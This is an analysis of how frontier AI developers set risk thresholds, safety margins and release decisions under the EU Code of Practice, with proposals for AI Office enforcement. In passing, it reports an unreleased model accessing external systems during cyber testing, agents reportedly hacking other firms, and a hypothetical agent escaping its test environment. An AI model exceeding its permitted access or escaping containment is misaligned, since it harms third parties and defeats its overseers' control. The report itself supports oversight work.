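| Version | Undated | Version 3.1, 17 April 2026 |
| Cyber tiers | Tier 1: help no better than public resources, or technical help with known methods. Tier 2: "substantial capability uplift" that lets small organisations scale up attacks. Tier 3: finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carrying out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal | One level: enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
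| Measurable? | OpenAI calls the tiers measurable and sets pass marks in advance, but does not publish them here | Google DeepMind uses early-warning tests, but gives no task or score for the level |
| Figure for harm or probability | None in the tiers; the general definition of systemic risk includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses | None in the level |
| Margin | A model counts as over a threshold if OpenAI cannot rule this out; no figure | An "alert threshold" gives warning before a model reaches the level; no figure |
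| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from its Safety Advisory Group; the board of the Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk for the EU | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |

OpenAI's wording leaves much to judgement. If a model breaks into 3 of 10 test networks with ordinary protection, one tester might conclude that it can attack "reasonably hardened targets", as Tier 2 requires, while another might conclude that it is too unreliable. Under METR's eight-hour test, both could at least compare the model's success rate with a 50 percent threshold. OpenAI may have an equally definite test in its full Framework, which is available to the AI Office but not to the public.

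For biological and chemical weapons, Tiers 2 and 3 repeat almost word for word the "High" and "Critical" thresholds of OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025. The cyber tiers probably correspond in the same way. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, criticises the High cyber threshold as vague and the Critical one as extremely high. It also raises the concern that AI could greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates their work. OpenAI can answer that Tier 2 mentions automation only as one way of removing the obstacles to larger attacks, but that reading broadens the tier without making it easier to measure.

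The figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion probably come from the Californian law, which sets specific thresholds. They help define which risks OpenAI has to manage, but not how much of such a risk it may accept. The Dutch guide value for chemical sites paired 50 deaths with a yearly frequency of 4 in 10 million. OpenAI gives no frequency, so a model with a 1 in 100 chance of causing such an accident and one with a 1 in 10 million chance fall under the same definition.

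Google DeepMind's level is closer to a limit on risk because "expected harm" combines probability and severity. It measures added harm relative to a world without generative AI, so the baseline does not rise when a competitor releases a more dangerous model. But a tester would still need to know how much expected harm counts as "severe".

Google DeepMind uses a different baseline when it decides whether to release a model that has reached the level. It considers what other public models can do and how well their developers have protected them. If a similar model with weaker safeguards is already available, Google DeepMind regards the added risk of its own release as likely to be low. The rest of the rule is circular, because it allows release if the company judges that safeguards have brought the remaining risk to "an acceptable level".

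For misuse, this check on safeguards applies only to external release. Google DeepMind considers background checks and access restrictions enough to control misuse by its own staff, and separately requires adequate protection against theft. The Code also requires providers to find the risks from their own use of a model acceptable, so the AI Office could ask Google DeepMind for evidence that its staff controls are enough.

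OpenAI's summary contains no tiers for harmful manipulation, one of the four risks for which the Code requires them, and OpenAI describes its approach to that risk as exploratory. It lists the other three, but not manipulation, among the risks whose probability and severity it currently estimates. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release suits manipulation better than testing beforehand. The Code still requires a tier, even if OpenAI is right about safeguards. Google DeepMind has defined a level for manipulation, which it also calls exploratory.

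### Criteria at other companies

xAI has published numerical limits, but they concern a model's behaviour instead of the harm it might cause. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which sets companies' policies beside Measure 4.1 of the Code, describes two limits in xAI's framework of 20 August 2025. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry on an internal test, and it must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test of honesty. The comparison lists no separate number for cyber offence.

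It is easy to check whether a test result meets these limits, but the result is little indication of how dangerous a model is. A model just under the limit would answer almost 5,000 of 100,000 restricted questions from users if it behaved as it did in the test. The harm would depend on whether those answers helped someone build a weapon. A model that lied 49 percent of the time on MASK would pass. The Future of Life Institute also found that xAI had not connected the limits to particular scenarios or safeguards.

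xAI's numbers do not fit the Code's rule on units very well either. The rate of restricted answers mainly reflects how often a model refuses, and dishonesty is a tendency, so neither describes what the model is capable of.

Microsoft grades each dangerous ability as low, medium, high or critical. It chose qualitative thresholds for their flexibility while the science is still developing, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR listed 12 companies with published policies in December 2025. Mistral AI, the main European developer among the signatories, was not one of them. The Code requires providers to publish summaries only in some circumstances, so this is not in itself a breach.

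The Future of Life Institute found little explanation of how companies had chosen their limits. OpenAI had not explained its choice, and Anthropic had written that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold for weapons risks. Measure 4.1 requires a justification, so the lack of explanation is a more serious weakness than the missing number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reached a similar verdict after scoring 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The scores cover only what companies had put in their frameworks by December 2025, and a company can do more than it publishes.

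### Margins in practice

OpenAI creates a margin by treating a model as having crossed a threshold unless it can show that the model is below it. It also treats the ability its testers find as a minimum, since better tools or prompts may later bring out more.

OpenAI had reason to be cautious, because its models' scores on one set of hacking challenges rose from 27 percent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI then began planning as though every new model could reach the High level. If a tier had started at 50 percent, GPT-5 would have stayed below it even with a 20-point safety margin, but the model released three months later would have exceeded it by 26 points.

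Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds to give warning if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. It can test more often or adjust the thresholds if progress is faster than expected. If a model triggers an alert but the company judges it still far from the critical level, the company may update the threshold as part of its response. There may be good reasons for that, such as a test that has become too easy. But the company can then change its margin after seeing a result, and an outsider would need the old threshold, the new one and the reasons for the change to judge whether it fixed a problem or merely suited the company.

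Anthropic's experience suggests that a provider can write down a precise safety margin without being able to measure it. An early version of its policy mentioned a "scaling buffer", meaning roughly that a model should be able to grow sixfold before it became dangerous. According to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted in October 2024 that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead, because it could not confidently predict a buffer with its techniques. Anthropic considered the risk minimal at the time.

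In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It treated the model as below the threshold and published a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Under OpenAI's rule, enough doubt puts a model over the threshold, so the two companies could classify their models differently despite similar uncertainty.

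### Pauses and published tiers

A tier should matter most when it stops a company from doing something profitable. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an unreleased model. OpenAI's voluntary policy requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, even if the company does not plan to release it.

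Eleven days later, OpenAI announced tighter controls on its research systems after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The pause is consistent with the published tier, but the incident alone could have prompted it, so the timing does not show that the tier caused the pause.

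Astra also exposed a problem with OpenAI's regulatory document. If Critical corresponds to Tier 3, and OpenAI treats a model as having reached that tier when it cannot rule that out, then Astra was in the highest cyber tier in the summary. The Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, so OpenAI would have to define a fourth tier. According to eWeek, OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules in August.

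Anthropic's delay is harder to connect to a tier. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has stated explicitly that the company may pause development even when the policy does not require it. The company could therefore delay training without finding that a model had crossed a threshold, so the delay is weak evidence that its published thresholds constrain it.

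### Who makes the decision

At each company, employees or board members decide whether a risk is acceptable. The Future of Life Institute compared the arrangements in 2025. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision, which then went to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission. OpenAI's leadership could reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, but a board committee could reverse the leadership's decision. xAI had not named an oversight body or explained how it decided on releases, and it argued that a model's benefits might outweigh a risk shown by a test.

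Anthropic has since given outsiders somewhat more influence. From April 2026 the Trust could request external review of the company's risk reports, and Anthropic needed the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. Google DeepMind made a smaller change. Its new governance section is one paragraph on clearly defined responsibilities and escalation, and does not name the people or committees responsible. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the update overall but calls this section "thin" and criticises the reliance on internal judgement.

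The Code lets a provider's own staff make risk acceptance decisions, provided that the provider assigns responsibility clearly and has a committee or independent body to oversee them. Outside reviewers can test the evidence for a decision. But if the provider's criterion is lenient, they may find that the provider applied it correctly even though the public is still exposed to too much risk.

### What the AI Office can do about a lax criterion

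Suppose a provider's lowest cyber tier begins with a model that can shut down several national power grids without human help. The provider's new model can break into most company networks but cannot attack a power grid. The provider complies fully with its own criterion when it places the new model below that tier and sells it with weak safeguards.

The AI Office could first request the provider's test results, its estimates of probability and severity, and its reasons for starting the tier at such an extreme ability. If the answers were unconvincing, it could test the model itself and then order the provider to reduce the risk or, in a serious case, to take the model off the market.

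It could also fine the provider. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the 3 percent limit is €600 million. For one with a turnover of €100 million, 3 percent is only €3 million, so the fixed limit of €15 million applies.

Officials can act more easily against a provider that breaks its own rule than against one whose rule is too weak. If a Framework requires identity checks at a certain tier and the provider skips them, officials can check the product against the Framework. To challenge the power-grid tier, they would have to show that it was not "appropriate", that the provider had failed to justify it, or that the provider had not adequately assessed and mitigated the risk under Article 55. The provider could argue at length about the meaning of "appropriate", but it could not win just by showing that it had followed the Code, because adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

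The AI Office first used these powers in August 2026, when it sent information requests. In October it was reportedly investigating the hacking of other firms by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. Officials can use such an incident to test a criterion. If a provider had justified its model by assuming that safeguards would keep an agent inside a test environment, and the agent got out, the AI Office would have evidence against both the assumption and the safeguards.

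Members of the public can check much less. CSET criticised the Code's limited publication rules for reducing outside scrutiny of providers' practices. An academic who suspects that a company's risk acceptance criteria are too lenient may be unable to find out what they are.

### Determining the state of the art

Signatories promise a "state-of-the-art" Framework, evaluations and risk modelling. The Code sets the state of the art above accepted best practice, so a provider cannot defend a weak method merely by pointing out that its competitors use it.

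In the power-grid example, the AI Office could cite METR's eight-hour test as evidence that testers can measure dangerous abilities well below the provider's tier, and argue that a Framework with no lower tier is behind the forefront of research. This would not prove that eight hours is the right limit, and METR does not consider its own template state-of-the-art. But the provider would have to explain why it had ignored a measurable alternative.

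That argument requires a way to decide what the forefront is. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, April 2026) proposes one. Researchers from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, The Future Society and other organisations wrote the memo, and one of them, Marta Ziosi, is a vice-chair of the Code. They argue that providers' practice alone cannot determine the state of the art, and that academics, civil society and independent experts can also advance it if their claims survive peer review, independent reproduction or a structured consultation of experts.

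A method would have to meet three criteria. It must be available, meaning providers can feasibly adopt it now. It must be proportionate, balancing effectiveness against burden well, though a high or uncertain risk can justify a more burdensome method. And people outside the company must be able to verify its results.

A provider could adopt METR's cyber test now, since it needs hacking challenges, human experts who are timed solving them, and a model to attempt them. Building and timing eight-hour challenges is expensive, but easier to justify for a model that many criminals might use. Verification is the hardest part, because future models could learn the answers from their training data if the provider published the challenges, and nobody else could reproduce the result if it kept them secret. Eder and colleagues would allow partial disclosure where openness would create a security problem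 or make a method less effective. The provider could, for instance, give the challenges to the AI Office and publish only how it had chosen them.

The process starts when someone identifies a gap in current practice, perhaps because a new risk has appeared. Companies or outside researchers then develop methods to fill the gap and send the evidence to the AI Office. The AI Office assesses the evidence, with help from its scientific panel where necessary, and announces whether the state of the art has changed.

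The Future Society (2026) sets out five recommendations for making this work. The AI Office should:

- issue guidance on how to assess a method, including how to judge its effectiveness;
- create secure channels for submitting and sharing evidence;
- let the scientific panel give opinions on disputed or important claims;
- collect findings regularly from existing expert networks, such as AI safety institutes;
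- keep a register of state-of-the-art methods, with restricted access to sensitive details.

In a dispute with a provider, a register would let an official point to a dated entry instead of having to prove both that a better method exists and that the provider should have known about it. It would also help smaller providers, which may not have the staff to follow every new paper.

The proposed register is less useful where experts disagree. Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on the state of the art in risk modelling, so the AI Office would have to list several methods or choose between them. It would also need enough specialists to assess the submissions.

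More fundamentally, scientific review can establish whether a test measures hacking ability accurately, but not how much hacking the public should tolerate. The AI Office could call a provider's limit inappropriate, but it could not determine the right limit from the state of the art.

### Forecasts and European standards

The Commission also works on these questions with the companies in a Signatory Taskforce. The Code already requires providers to estimate when a future model will exceed the highest risk tier that any of their existing models has reached. According to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*, the taskforce discussed using structured forecasting methods for this estimate at its third meeting. It also discussed realistic scenarios for testing harmful manipulation in chatbots, other firms' applications and agents.

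The Commission is considering combining the companies' forecasts into an industry-wide picture, including trends in computing power, data and algorithmic efficiency. This would be difficult because the companies use different tiers. If OpenAI expected to pass its Tier 2 in March and Google DeepMind expected to reach its cyber level in September, this would not mean OpenAI was six months ahead, because the two companies describe different abilities. The Commission could also ask all the companies to forecast results on the same tests. It could then compare their progress on a common scale, but the companies would still lack a common limit on risk.

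A European standard could go further, but CEN-CENELEC's draft of May 2026 covers AI systems rather than general-purpose models and sets no acceptable level of risk. A harmonised standard for general-purpose models would replace the Code and have more legal force. If that standard also left the acceptable level to each company, a lenient criterion could become harder to challenge than it is now.
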